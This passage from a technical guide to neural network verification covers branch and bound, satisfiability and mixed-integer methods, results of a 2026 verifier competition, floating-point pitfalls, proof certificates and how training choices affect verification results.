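| Range of x1 | Straight-line bound | Result |
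|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.07 | Holds |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | -0.07 | Cut again |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.04 | Holds |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.08 | Holds |

Splitting the input ranges is simple and narrows the ranges of all the neurons. It works well for networks with few inputs. Halving each of the five collision-avoidance inputs once gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for 30 inputs gives about a billion. For image classifiers, Bunel and colleagues recommend splitting on ReLUs. They choose the ReLU by quickly estimating how much each possible split would raise the lower bound, a rule they call BaBSR.

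Splitting every undecided ReLU makes the network linear on each piece, but Xu and colleagues proved that this doesn't guarantee an answer if the bounding method ignores the conditions that define the pieces. The claim about B in the square around (0.5, 0.25) is an example. In the piece where x1 <= x2, h2 is 0 and the margin for B is 1 - x1 - x2. The minimum of this margin over the whole square is -0.15, at (0.7, 0.45), but that point is outside the piece because x1 is greater than x2. Within the piece, the minimum is 0.1. A verifier that ignored the condition would be unable to decide the claim, even with no ReLUs left to split.

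A linear program can include such conditions, but solving one for every piece is slow. Xu and colleagues therefore used linear programs only when the cheaper bounds got stuck, which makes the method complete. They compared it with BaBSR using linear programs throughout, on classifiers for small colour photographs. Both methods used the same basic rule for choosing ReLUs, and each claim had a limit of one hour:

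| Network and claims | Linear programs: average time | Pieces | Timed out | Mostly linear bound propagation: average time | Pieces | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network, easy | 523 s | 585 | 0% | 12 s | 2,589 | 0% |
| Base network, hard | 2,875 s | 1,843 | 35.2% | 634 s | 96,755 | 13.0% |
| Deeper network | 2,855 s | 365 | 54.0% | 82 s | 1,439 | 1.6% |

On the easy claims, the faster method needed over four times as many pieces but spent about 0.005 seconds on each, compared with 0.9 seconds for the slower method. Much of the speedup probably comes from using a GPU. Another GPU method that avoided linear programs was almost as fast as the first on the easy claims and slightly faster on the hard ones, but it took nearly three times as long on the deeper network.

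### Satisfiability solving

A satisfiability solver searches for values that meet all the conditions for a counterexample. Reluplex, the verifier by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method for linear programs. It assigns a value to every input and neuron, then repairs broken conditions one at a time. It allows a neuron's output to differ temporarily from the value its input determines.

With epsilon = 0.6, h1 is on everywhere, so the solver can replace it by x1 + x2. One possible search then goes like this:

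| x1 | x2 | h2 | Broken condition | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | The margin is 1 and should be at most 0 | Raise h2 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | h2 should be ReLU(0) = 0 | Make x1 - x2 equal to 1 |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 1 | None | Stop: counterexample with margin -0.2 |

The solver found this counterexample without splitting. With epsilon = 0.4, there is no counterexample, so repairs alone can't succeed. The solver eventually splits on h2 and finds a contradiction in each case. If h2 is off, x1 + x2 would have to be at most 1, but it is at least 1.2. If h2 is on, x2 would have to be at most 0.5, but it is at least 0.6.

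Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often narrowed the ranges enough to settle all the others. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies which splits caused it. If it has made eight splits and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can undo the last three immediately instead of exploring their alternatives.

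These techniques made a large difference. Katz and colleagues gave Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers eight simple questions about two collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight in 2 to 93 seconds. The integer-programming solver Gurobi answered three, Yices and MathSat answered two each, and CVC4 and Z3 answered none.

In Bunel and colleagues' terms, Reluplex is a form of branch and bound with rather loose bounds. It limits an undecided ReLU's output to at most u but doesn't use the sloping line. In our example, this gives -0.6, which is no better than intervals. Newer tools combine the two approaches. For example, NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, learns from contradictions as satisfiability solvers do but uses tighter bounds on the neurons.

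### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. To describe an undecided ReLU, we add a variable d that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For h2 with epsilon = 0.4, the conditions are:

```
h2 >= 0            h2 <= 0.8 d
h2 >= x1 - x2      h2 <= x1 - x2 + 0.8 (1 - d)
```

If d = 0, the top line forces h2 to be 0. If d = 1, the bottom line forces h2 to be x1 - x2. An existing solver such as Gurobi can then minimise the margin. The solver first lets d take any value from 0 to 1, which gives exactly the triangle described earlier, and then tries d = 0 and d = 1 separately.

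The 0.8s in these conditions come from l and u. Wider limits would still be correct but would make the first bound looser and the search longer, so verifiers usually run a bounding method that takes little compute before building the program. Building a program lets someone use a mature commercial solver instead of writing one, but large networks produce very large programs. The developers of alpha-beta-CROWN use this approach only for smaller networks.

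### Which method to try first

| Method | Complete? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | No | One run per input, once L is known |
| Intervals | No | About two runs of the network |
| Linear bound propagation | No | About one pass per bound, including bounds for hidden neurons |
| Linear program with triangles | No | One large linear program, or more for better limits |
| Satisfiability solving | Yes | Number of cases can double with each undecided ReLU |
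| Mixed-integer programming | Yes | The same, with a linear program for each case |
| Branch and bound on ReLUs | Yes, if it checks the conditions for each piece | The same, but often with cheaper bounds |

"Complete" here assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited time. Because the problem is hard in the worst case, no method in the table is fast on every network.

It makes sense to start with a point check at the centre and a short gradient search, because a counterexample makes a proof attempt pointless. Linear bound propagation should come next. If it returns "unknown", the next step is branch and bound, splitting the input ranges if there are only a handful of inputs and splitting on ReLUs for images. Mixed-integer programming is worth trying on a small network or when only a few ReLUs are undecided. The Lipschitz method is better when someone needs quick guarantees for very many inputs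 and can accept small radii.

SuperSimple's results in the 2026 competition indicate roughly how many claims the first steps can decide. The tool runs a gradient search and then linear bound propagation, but it never splits. According to Ladner and colleagues, it refuted 1,007 claims, 85% of the winner's total, but proved only 544, or 27%.

The second figure probably understates what simple bounds can do in ordinary use, because the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer problem sets excluded claims that a basic CROWN-like method could already prove. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 claims, one fewer than the winner. On the collision-avoidance networks, it proved only 54 of the 139 true claims, so splitting was clearly necessary there.

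### The 2026 competition

The competition's main part, the regular track, had 3,373 claims in 24 sets. The best tool in each set received 100 points, and the others received a share in proportion to their results. Every set therefore counted equally, however many claims it contained, and wrong answers cost points, so the order doesn't always follow the number of solved claims. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

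| Place | Tool | Main method | Score | "Holds" | "Violated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alpha-beta-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Several bounding methods, branch and bound | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Satisfiability solving with neuron bounds | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
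| 5 | NNV | Star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | Zonotopes, splitting | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| 7 | Bright | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| 8 | n2v | Star sets and related shapes | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | Gradient search, linear bounds | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
| 10 | ACT | Branch and bound | 650.3 | 799 | 759 |
| 11 | nnenum | Star sets | 489.3 | 683 | 695 |
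| 12 | SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation | 450.8 | 204 | 355 |
| 13 | Agate | Intervals, input splitting | 0 | 254 | 0 |

Zonotopes and star sets are shapes that enclose all the values a layer can produce. Like straight-line bounds, they keep track of how neurons depend on the same inputs.

The winner solved 3,164 claims, or 94%. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that it had also won the previous year, when NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. In both years, the best tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound on GPUs. A new user may not match these results immediately, because the developers chose their own tools' settings and leading verifiers can be complicated to configure.

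Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its two developers built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, and it came within 3% of the winner's score. The field's well-documented methods and many test problems must have helped.

The networks ranged from a few hundred weights and biases to 138 million, but size did not predict difficulty well. The winner proved all 18 claims about the largest network, VGGNet-16. In some of those claims, only one pixel varies, which leaves few ReLUs undecided. The winner solved only 123 of 200 claims about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers multiply varying quantities by each other and contain softmax, so linear bounds on ReLUs are not enough to bound their outputs. Another tool, ACT, answered "holds" for all 200 claims, and no other tool found a counterexample. No tool proved any of the 45 claims about traffic-sign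 classifiers whose neurons output only -1 or 1, although the winner refuted 36 of them.

Another set of problems tested the effect of undecided ReLUs directly. It mixed original networks with versions rewritten by ReluSplitter, a program that increases the number of undecided ReLUs without changing the function the network computes. SuperSimple proved 28 of the 96 true claims, while the two leading tools proved all of them.

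The organisers also included 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, using a translation much like the one in the proof that verification is hard. The winner decided all of them. The proof concerns how the time grows as formulas get larger, so this result doesn't contradict it.

### Collision avoidance in 2017 and 2026

Verification times for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks can be compared across nine years because the competition still uses the original networks and properties. The table compares the 2017 times from Katz and colleagues with PyRAT's 2026 times. The 2026 results list the claims by number, without property names, but their order and answers match the original list.

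| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (45 networks) | 394,517 s for 41 networks, 4 timed out | About 73 s for all 45 | Holds |
| 5 | 19,355 s | 3.2 s | Holds |
| 6 | 180,288 s | 10.3 s | Holds |
| 7 | Timed out | 1.8 s | Violated |
| 8 | 40,102 s | 1.4 s | Violated |
| 9 | 99,634 s | 2.1 s | Holds |
| 10 | 19,944 s | 1.6 s | Holds |

Reluplex took about four and a half days on Property 1, with an average of 37,000 splits per proved network. PyRAT took less than three seconds for each network, after about 7.5 seconds of start-up time that the competition doesn't count.

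Better hardware accounts for some of the difference, since PyRAT ran on a modern GPU. But nnenum, which used 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU, also proved property 1 for all 45 networks, in about eight minutes in total. Much of the improvement must therefore come from better algorithms or from running many calculations in parallel.

The most useful change is that alpha-beta-CROWN now finds a counterexample to property 7 in 0.37 seconds. This property requires that the network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, and in 2017 nobody could tell whether the network met it.

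## Checking the verifier's answer

A verifier supports "violated" with an input that anyone can test, but it usually gives no evidence for "holds".

### "Violated"

To confirm a counterexample from the verifier, we check that the input lies in the region and then run the network on it. If the scores break the output condition, the claim is false, even if the verifier has bugs. It's best to run the network in the software that will be used in practice, and to compare the result with the claim as stated in words as well as with the file that encodes it, in case the file has a mistake.

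Rounding can invalidate a correct counterexample. Writing a 32-bit floating-point number as text without loss can take nine significant digits, so a tool that prints only six may print a different point from the one it found. If a region's upper bound is 0.1, the nearest 32-bit number is about 0.1000000015, which is just outside the region, so a search that moves to the edge has to stop at the next lower 32-bit number.

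Agate, one of the new entries in the 2026 competition, did very badly at this stage. Its developer told Ladner and colleagues that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples had made them invalid. Agate received 661 penalties on the sentence classifiers, where 662 claims are known to be false, so its search was probably finding real violations that the tool then reported incorrectly.

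### Tolerances in the competition

Until 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small fixed amount, to allow for rounding. But a tolerance on the inputs makes the region larger, which can turn a true claim into a false one. Take the example network with epsilon = 0.49998, and suppose the tolerance is 0.0001:

```
region                    both inputs from 0.50002 to 1.49998
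lowest margin             2 x 0.50002 - 1 =  0.00004     the claim holds

with the tolerance        x2 may be as low as 0.49992
margin at (1, 0.49992)    2 x 0.49992 - 1 = -0.00016     "violated"
```

One verifier could prove the claim while another returned (1, 0.49992), and the old rules could count both answers as correct.

Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly in the region. The organisers ignore the tool's reported scores and run the network themselves in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files. If the resulting scores break the claim exactly, the counterexample is correct, and every tool that answered "holds" receives a penalty. If the scores miss breaking the claim by at most 0.0001, the organisers put the counterexample in a separate class. The tool that reported it still gets full points, but the tools that answered "holds" receive no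 penalty.

In the example, (1, 0.49992) is now a wrong answer because it is outside the region. The point (1, 0.50002) is inside, and its margin of 0.00004 is small enough for the separate class. A tool that returned this point would get full points, and so would a tool that proved the claim, so contradictory answers can still both earn points, but only when the scores are this close to a tie. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because a different version of the software could still change the verdict on such an input.

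### "Unknown"

"Unknown" is not evidence for or against the claim. For example, Reluplex timed out on some collision-avoidance claims in 2017. Of these, property 7 turned out to be false and property 1 true.

A verifier that stops without deciding a claim may still have computed a useful bound. For the square with epsilon = 0.4, the straight-line bound on the margin was -0.2. This leaves the claim undecided but proves that label A's score is never more than 0.2 below label B's in that square.

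Timeouts are common even with the best tools. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of alpha-beta-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per claim, the verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 claims undecided, and the share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks. Reports of such results should list undecided claims separately, because counting them as violations would overstate how many violations were found.

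### "Holds"

To accept "holds" without further evidence, we have to trust the verifier's mathematics, code and arithmetic. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers can have more than 20,000 lines of code, and that there have been multiple reports of tools declaring a network safe when it wasn't.

A second verifier can help check the answer, but mainly if it is built differently from the first. SuperSimple and alpha-beta-CROWN use the same library to compute bounds, so a bug in that library could make both tools return the same wrong answer.

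### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network that runs on a computer. Most verifiers analyze a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of every operation. The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits.

The example network shows what can go wrong. Let x1 = 1, and let x2 be the next 32-bit number above 0.5, which is about 0.50000006:

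| | Exact | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Score A = x1 + x2 | 1.50000006 | 1.5 |
| x1 - x2 | 0.49999994 | 0.49999994 |
| Score B = (x1 - x2) + 1 | 1.49999994 | 1.5 |
| Margin for A | 0.00000012 | 0 |

Between 1 and 2, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000012 apart. Each exact score lies halfway between 1.5 and one of its neighbours, and both round to 1.5. A verifier could therefore correctly prove that A wins on the exact scores, yet the classifier produces a tie when it runs, which counts as a violation.

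The order of additions can also change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't store the next whole number. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding their sum gives 16,777,218. Two machines can run the same network file and get slightly different scores because they add the numbers in a different order.

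Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. SoftSign(x) is x / (1 + |x|), which always rises as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it can fall:

```
x = 15               15 / 16                        =  0.9375
x = 15.00000286      exact:   x / 16.00000286       =  0.93750001
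                     32-bit:  x / 16.00000381       =  0.93749994
```

The computer rounds the denominator up, which makes the result too small. A proof that assumed that SoftSign always increases would not hold for this program.

In 2021, Jia and Rinard published a paper on exploiting verified networks through floating-point error, which Alsmann and colleagues cite as showing that ignoring limited precision can have severe consequences. According to Manino and colleagues, floating-point discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce.

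An ordinary photograph is unlikely to produce two scores that differ only in the seventh digit, but an attacker can search for an input that does. One defence is to prove a slightly stronger claim, that the exact margin is always larger than the total rounding error. In the example with epsilon below 0.5, the network performs three additions that can each introduce an error of at most about 0.00000012. If we prove that the exact margin is always at least 0.000001, rounding can't change the label. For a large network, we would need to bound the combined error of millions of operations, which is harder.

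The verifier's own calculations also involve rounding. If the true lower bound is very slightly negative, rounding can make the computed bound positive, and the verifier then wrongly reports "holds". A verifier can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point numbers when it runs on an ordinary processor, but their 2026 entry also used a GPU.

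Manino and colleagues tried the more direct approach of writing the network as a C program and giving it to verifiers made for ordinary software. These tools analyze the rounded numbers themselves. The researchers collected 912 test programs with known answers, from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They could find some answers by brute force, since a function of one 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible inputs.

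On average, the eight software verifiers tested gave the correct answer in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and no verdict in the rest. Roughly one in five of their verdicts was therefore wrong. The tools also couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. This approach can't yet replace a neural network verifier, even though it addresses a more realistic question.

### Testing verifiers on known answers

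The organisers of the competition usually don't know in advance whether a claim is true. They notice that a tool has wrongly answered "holds" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two of the problem sets were designed to test the verifiers themselves.

SoundnessBench tests verifiers on networks that contain counterexamples and were trained to hide them from attacks. Its makers know where these points are and can keep them secret from verifier developers. Zhou and colleagues used it to find bugs in alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every claim in the set was false in the 2025 competition, so any "holds" result revealed a bug. But a tool that never returned "holds" would have passed that test. The 2026 version has 60 claims, and several tools proved 14 of them.

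The other set, SAT ReLU, consists of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with known answers. Half of the formulas have a solution, which makes the claim false, and half have none. This tests both kinds of answer:

| Tool | SoundnessBench: "holds" | "Violated" | Penalties | SAT ReLU: "holds" | "Violated" | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
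| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 34 | 14 |

The table counts only accepted answers under "holds" and "violated". A penalty can mean either that another tool refuted a "holds" answer or that the tool's own counterexample was missing or invalid, and the published totals don't separate the two. The first kind of error is much more dangerous, because a user who relied on the answer would have no warning.

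Ladner and colleagues report these totals for the whole regular track:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 |
| Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright, n2v | 0 |

NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on the sentence classifiers, and those penalties reduced its score for that set to zero. If it had returned "unknown" for those 86 claims, it would have earned about 89 points on that set and narrowly overtaken PyRAT for third place.

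A tool with no recorded mistakes may still have made some, because a wrong "holds" is penalised only if someone finds a counterexample. This applies even to SAT ReLU, because the organisers are still considering whether to score tools against known answers.

The vision transformer problems illustrate the weakness. The people who proposed them had removed nearly all the claims for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT answered "holds" 200 times and got the full 100 points, while alpha-beta-CROWN, the winner, got 61.5 for 123 such answers. On the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, ACT proved 35 claims and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127. It would be unwise to rely on the 77 transformer answers that alpha-beta-CROWN couldn't confirm, although ACT may be better at transformers.

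Developers can also compare a verifier's intermediate results with runs of the network. Suppose that for epsilon = 0.4 a verifier calculates that h2 lies between 0 and 0.7. Running the example network at (1.4, 0.6) gives h2 = 0.8, so the calculated range must be wrong. ACT includes a check of this kind, which catches a wrong range only if one of the sampled inputs produces a value outside it.

### A verifier written by an AI model

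Vibecheck's developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model, mostly Opus 4.8, wrote the code from their instructions.

The organisers checked a counterexample for each of Vibecheck's 1,161 "violated" answers, so it doesn't matter for those answers who wrote the code. Its 1,947 "holds" answers depend on the code being correct, and the evidence for them is fairly good. Vibecheck received no penalties, decided all the SAT ReLU claims correctly and found 39 of the hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench. Older verifiers have had soundness bugs too, so a longer history wouldn't guarantee that the answers are correct.

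A coding assistant can keep running a verifier on public test problems and changing it until the errors disappear. Success on those problems is then weaker evidence that the verifier works on other kinds of networks. The same is true of human developers, but an assistant can try many more versions in two months. Secret test problems would help, and so would a proof that a separate program can check.

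### Proof certificates

A proof certificate records why no counterexample exists, in a form that another program can check without repeating the search. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers are usually too complex for anyone to prove their code correct. With certificates, we need to trust only the checker, which is much simpler.

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates to the verifier Marabou. Each certificate is a tree that follows Marabou's search, with two branches for each split on a ReLU. Each leaf, the end of a branch, contains the reason that case is impossible.

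For the square with epsilon = 0.4, the tree needs only one split. A counterexample would have to satisfy these conditions, where z2 is the sum that h2 receives and m is the margin:

```
x1 and x2 are between 0.6 and 1.4,  and  m <= 0

(1)  h1 = x1 + x2             (h1 is on everywhere in the square)
(2)  z2 = x1 - x2
(3)  m  = h1 - h2 - 1

            split on h2
           /           \
    h2 off              h2 on
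    h2 = 0              (4)  h2 = z2
    z2 <= 0             z2 >= 0
```

Each leaf stores one multiplier per equation. The checker multiplies the equations by these numbers and adds them up:

| Leaf | Multipliers | Resulting equation | Lowest possible m |
|---|---|---|---|
| h2 off | 1, 0, 1 | m = x1 + x2 - h2 - 1, with h2 = 0 | 0.6 + 0.6 - 1 = 0.2 |
| h2 on | 1, -1, 1, -1 | m = 2 × x2 - 1 | 2 × 0.6 - 1 = 0.2 |

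In both cases m is at least 0.2, but m is at most 0 at any counterexample, so neither case contains one. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution.

The checker must also check that the equations and bounds at the top match the network and the claim, and that every split covers both states of a ReLU that exists in the network. If the verifier used a shortcut, such as concluding that h1 is on because x1 + x2 is at least 1.2, the certificate records it as a lemma. The checker then confirms the bound and looks up the shortcut in a list of permitted rules.

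A verifier may narrow the ranges of its variables many thousands of times during its search, and storing a proof of every step would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead store one list of multipliers for each variable's current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. When the verifier improves a bound, it updates that bound's list so that the multipliers always refer to the original equations and to the bounds from the claim, the splits and the lemmas.

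They tested the method on four properties of the 45 collision-avoidance networks, 180 claims in all. Marabou returned "holds" for 113. The certificates for these had over 1.46 million leaves in total, an average of about 13,000 per claim. Every leaf needs a multiplier for each of the network's 305 or more equations, so an average certificate would contain about four million numbers if it stored every multiplier.

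The checker accepted all but 77 of the leaves. Those 77 affected 16 claims, and the other 97 claims passed completely. Isac and colleagues gave each rejected leaf to cvc5, a general-purpose solver that uses more reliable arithmetic. It took under 20 seconds per case to confirm that all 77 were impossible. Marabou's answers had been right, but rounding had probably introduced errors into some of its proofs. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate, not evidence that the claim is false.

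Producing the certificates added an average of 5.7% to the running time, and checking them was on average 66.5% faster than solving the original problems. The true overhead of producing certificates is probably higher, because Isac and colleagues had to turn off the parts of Marabou that didn't yet support them, and ran its preprocessing before recording began, so the certificates don't cover that step. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), verifiers still have to disable some optimisations when they produce proofs, which slows them down, and the proofs use a lot of memory.

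Much of a certificate is unnecessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method that traces which recorded facts contributed to the final contradictions and deletes the others. Its best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the problem set, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification itself took 7% to 20% longer.

The checker can also have bugs and rounding errors. Marabou's original checker is written in C++, like the verifier, and shares some of its risks. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote another in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, which let them prove the checker correct (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024). The certificate still describes a network with exact arithmetic, so it doesn't rule out the tie in the 32-bit example.

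The competition doesn't yet require certificates. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them for "holds" answers as a longer-term goal.

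## How training and later changes to the network affect an answer

A verifier's answer, with or without a certificate, applies to one particular network. The network's owner may later retrain, compress or rewrite it, and only some of these changes affect the answer.

### The same function has the same true answer

Whether a claim about inputs and outputs is true depends only on the function the network computes. Two networks that compute the same function have the same true answer to every such claim, even if they have different weights and their training had nothing in common. To build such a pair from the example network, we can double the weights into h1 and halve the weight out of it:

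```
original     h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)          score A = h1
rescaled     h1 = ReLU(2 x1 + 2 x2)      score A = 0.5 h1
```

ReLU(2z) is always twice ReLU(z), so score A is the same for every input. But rescaling can change whether a claim about a hidden neuron is true. In the square around (1, 1) with epsilon = 0.4, "h1 stays below 3" is true of the original network but false of the rescaled one, where h1 reaches 5.6. The principle also assumes exact arithmetic, since two ways of writing the same function can round differently.

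Whether a claim about a region is true depends only on the network's outputs inside that region. If we added a neuron ReLU(x1 - 5) to score B, the score would change only where x1 is above 5, which is outside the square, so the answer for the square would stay the same.

Training affects the true answer to a verification question only through the function it produces. Training on the same data can produce very different functions, some much harder to verify than others.

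### Ten training runs from one recipe

Training usually starts from random weights and shows the network its examples in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much the seed matters. They trained ten small image classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changing only the seed and stopping each run once test accuracy reached 99.4%. They ran alpha-beta-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network, allowing five minutes per image to prove local robustness around it. They repeated the experiment with a NASA dataset for recognising frost in pictures of Mars, stopping training at 84% accuracy.

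| Images | Epsilon | Claims proved, average of ten networks | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The digit networks' test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, about 500 times smaller than the spread in proved claims at epsilon = 0.007. The largest gap in proved claims between the best and worst networks was 83 points, and nobody could have predicted it from test accuracy.

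The figures count only claims proved within the time limit, so a timeout counts the same as a violation. Some of the spread may come from networks being harder to verify rather than less robust. The Mars results also cover very small regions, with every epsilon smaller than one brightness level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Le and Cao also split the 100 images into two halves of 50. For the digits, networks that did well on one half nearly always did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. For Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31. The Mars networks differed less from one another, so chance differences between the two halves probably affected their ranking more.

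Le and Cao compared these spreads with the improvements reported in 11 papers on provable robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, well below the spread for the digits. This is a good reason to train several networks before calling a method better, but I wouldn't dismiss the 11 results on this evidence.

The papers mostly studied networks trained for provable robustness, but Le and Cao used ordinary training and chose values of epsilon at which many claims were close to failing.

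An answer applies only to the set of weights that was checked. If a company proves a claim about its classifier and then repeats the training with a new random seed, the proof doesn't cover the new classifier.

If the company trains ten networks from different seeds and keeps the most robust one, any region claim already proved for that network remains true. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune, and that the chosen network may do no better on new images. Their objection applies to predictions about new images, not to the proved claims.

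### Training for provable robustness

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. With two labels, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(-margin)), so a larger margin for the correct label gives a smaller loss. Ordinary training uses the margin at each training example, while certified training uses a lower bound on the margin across the ball around the example. Reducing the certified loss therefore favors weights for which a verifier can prove a large margin.

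For the example network at (1, 1) with epsilon = 0.4, the possible losses are:

| Kind of training | Margin it uses | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1, at the centre | 0.31 |
| Adversarial | 0.2, the lowest that a gradient search finds | 0.60 |
| Certified, with intervals | -0.6, the interval bound | 1.04 |

The certified loss is never below the true worst-case loss, but a gradient search can miss the worst point and give a loss that is too low.

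Certified training can reduce its loss by making the network more robust or by making the bound tighter. Suppose training removed h2 from the example, leaving a margin of x1 + x2 - 1. Intervals would then give the exact minimum over the square, 0.2, and prove the claim. But the label at (1, 0.2) would change from B to A. If B was correct there, the network would be easier to verify but less accurate.

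Real networks show the same conflict. Kaulen and colleagues note that networks from certified training are generally far less accurate on unaltered images than ordinarily trained networks. Ladner and colleagues report on two networks with the same architecture, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The one trained for an epsilon of 2/255 labels 83.5% of the unaltered test images correctly, and the one trained for 8/255 labels 57.2%. Ordinary training commonly gives well over 90% accuracy on this dataset.

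Several methods try to reduce the cost. An early one starts with the ordinary loss and gradually shifts to the certified loss while increasing epsilon. A newer one, MTL-IBP, mixes the certified and adversarial losses:

```
loss  =  alpha x certified loss  +  (1 - alpha) x adversarial loss
```

With alpha = 0.5, the example's loss would be 0.82. Another method, SABR, computes interval bounds only for a smaller box around a point found by gradient search. This box can miss counterexamples elsewhere in the ball, so a low SABR loss doesn't prove there are none, and someone still has to run a verifier after training.

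The best training methods use interval bounds, even though these bounds are loose. Kaulen and colleagues compared methods across the full range of trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and provable robustness. SABR generally did better when ordinary accuracy was the priority, and MTL-IBP did better when provable robustness was. They also found that recent progress was much smaller than earlier papers had suggested, partly because those papers compared each method at a single setting, which was often poorly tuned.

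Some researchers make verification easier by training networks to have fewer undecided ReLUs, or by replacing some ReLUs with linear functions. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) points out that they are then no longer verifying the original network. This is fine if the altered network is the one people will use.

### Making the same claim harder to prove

A network can also become harder to verify without any change to the function it computes. ReluSplitter, the program used to make one of the 2026 competition's problem sets, does this deliberately by replacing a neuron that is always on with neurons that switch on and off (Li and Nguyen, 2025, *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*).

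Take the square around (1, 1) with epsilon = 0.32. There, x1 + x2 lies between 1.36 and 2.64, so h1 is always on, and the straight-line bound of 0.04 proves the claim without splitting. ReluSplitter could replace h1 as follows:

```
a  = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1.68)
b  = ReLU(1.68 - x1 - x2)
h1 = ReLU(a - b + 1.68)
```

Since a - b always equals x1 + x2 - 1.68, h1 has the same value as before. But a and b both switch inside the square, so three neurons are now undecided instead of one. The best bound from straight lines falls to -0.04. At (1, 0.68), for example, the lines allow b to be 0.24 and h2 to be 0.48, although their real values are 0 and 0.32. A verifier that relies on these bounds now has to split, for example on h2, before it can prove the claim.

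Li and Nguyen tested four verifiers on claims that were easy for the original networks. As a control, they added the same number of neurons without making more of them undecided. The table shows average and median times for 41 claims about digit classifiers, as multiples of the time for the original network:

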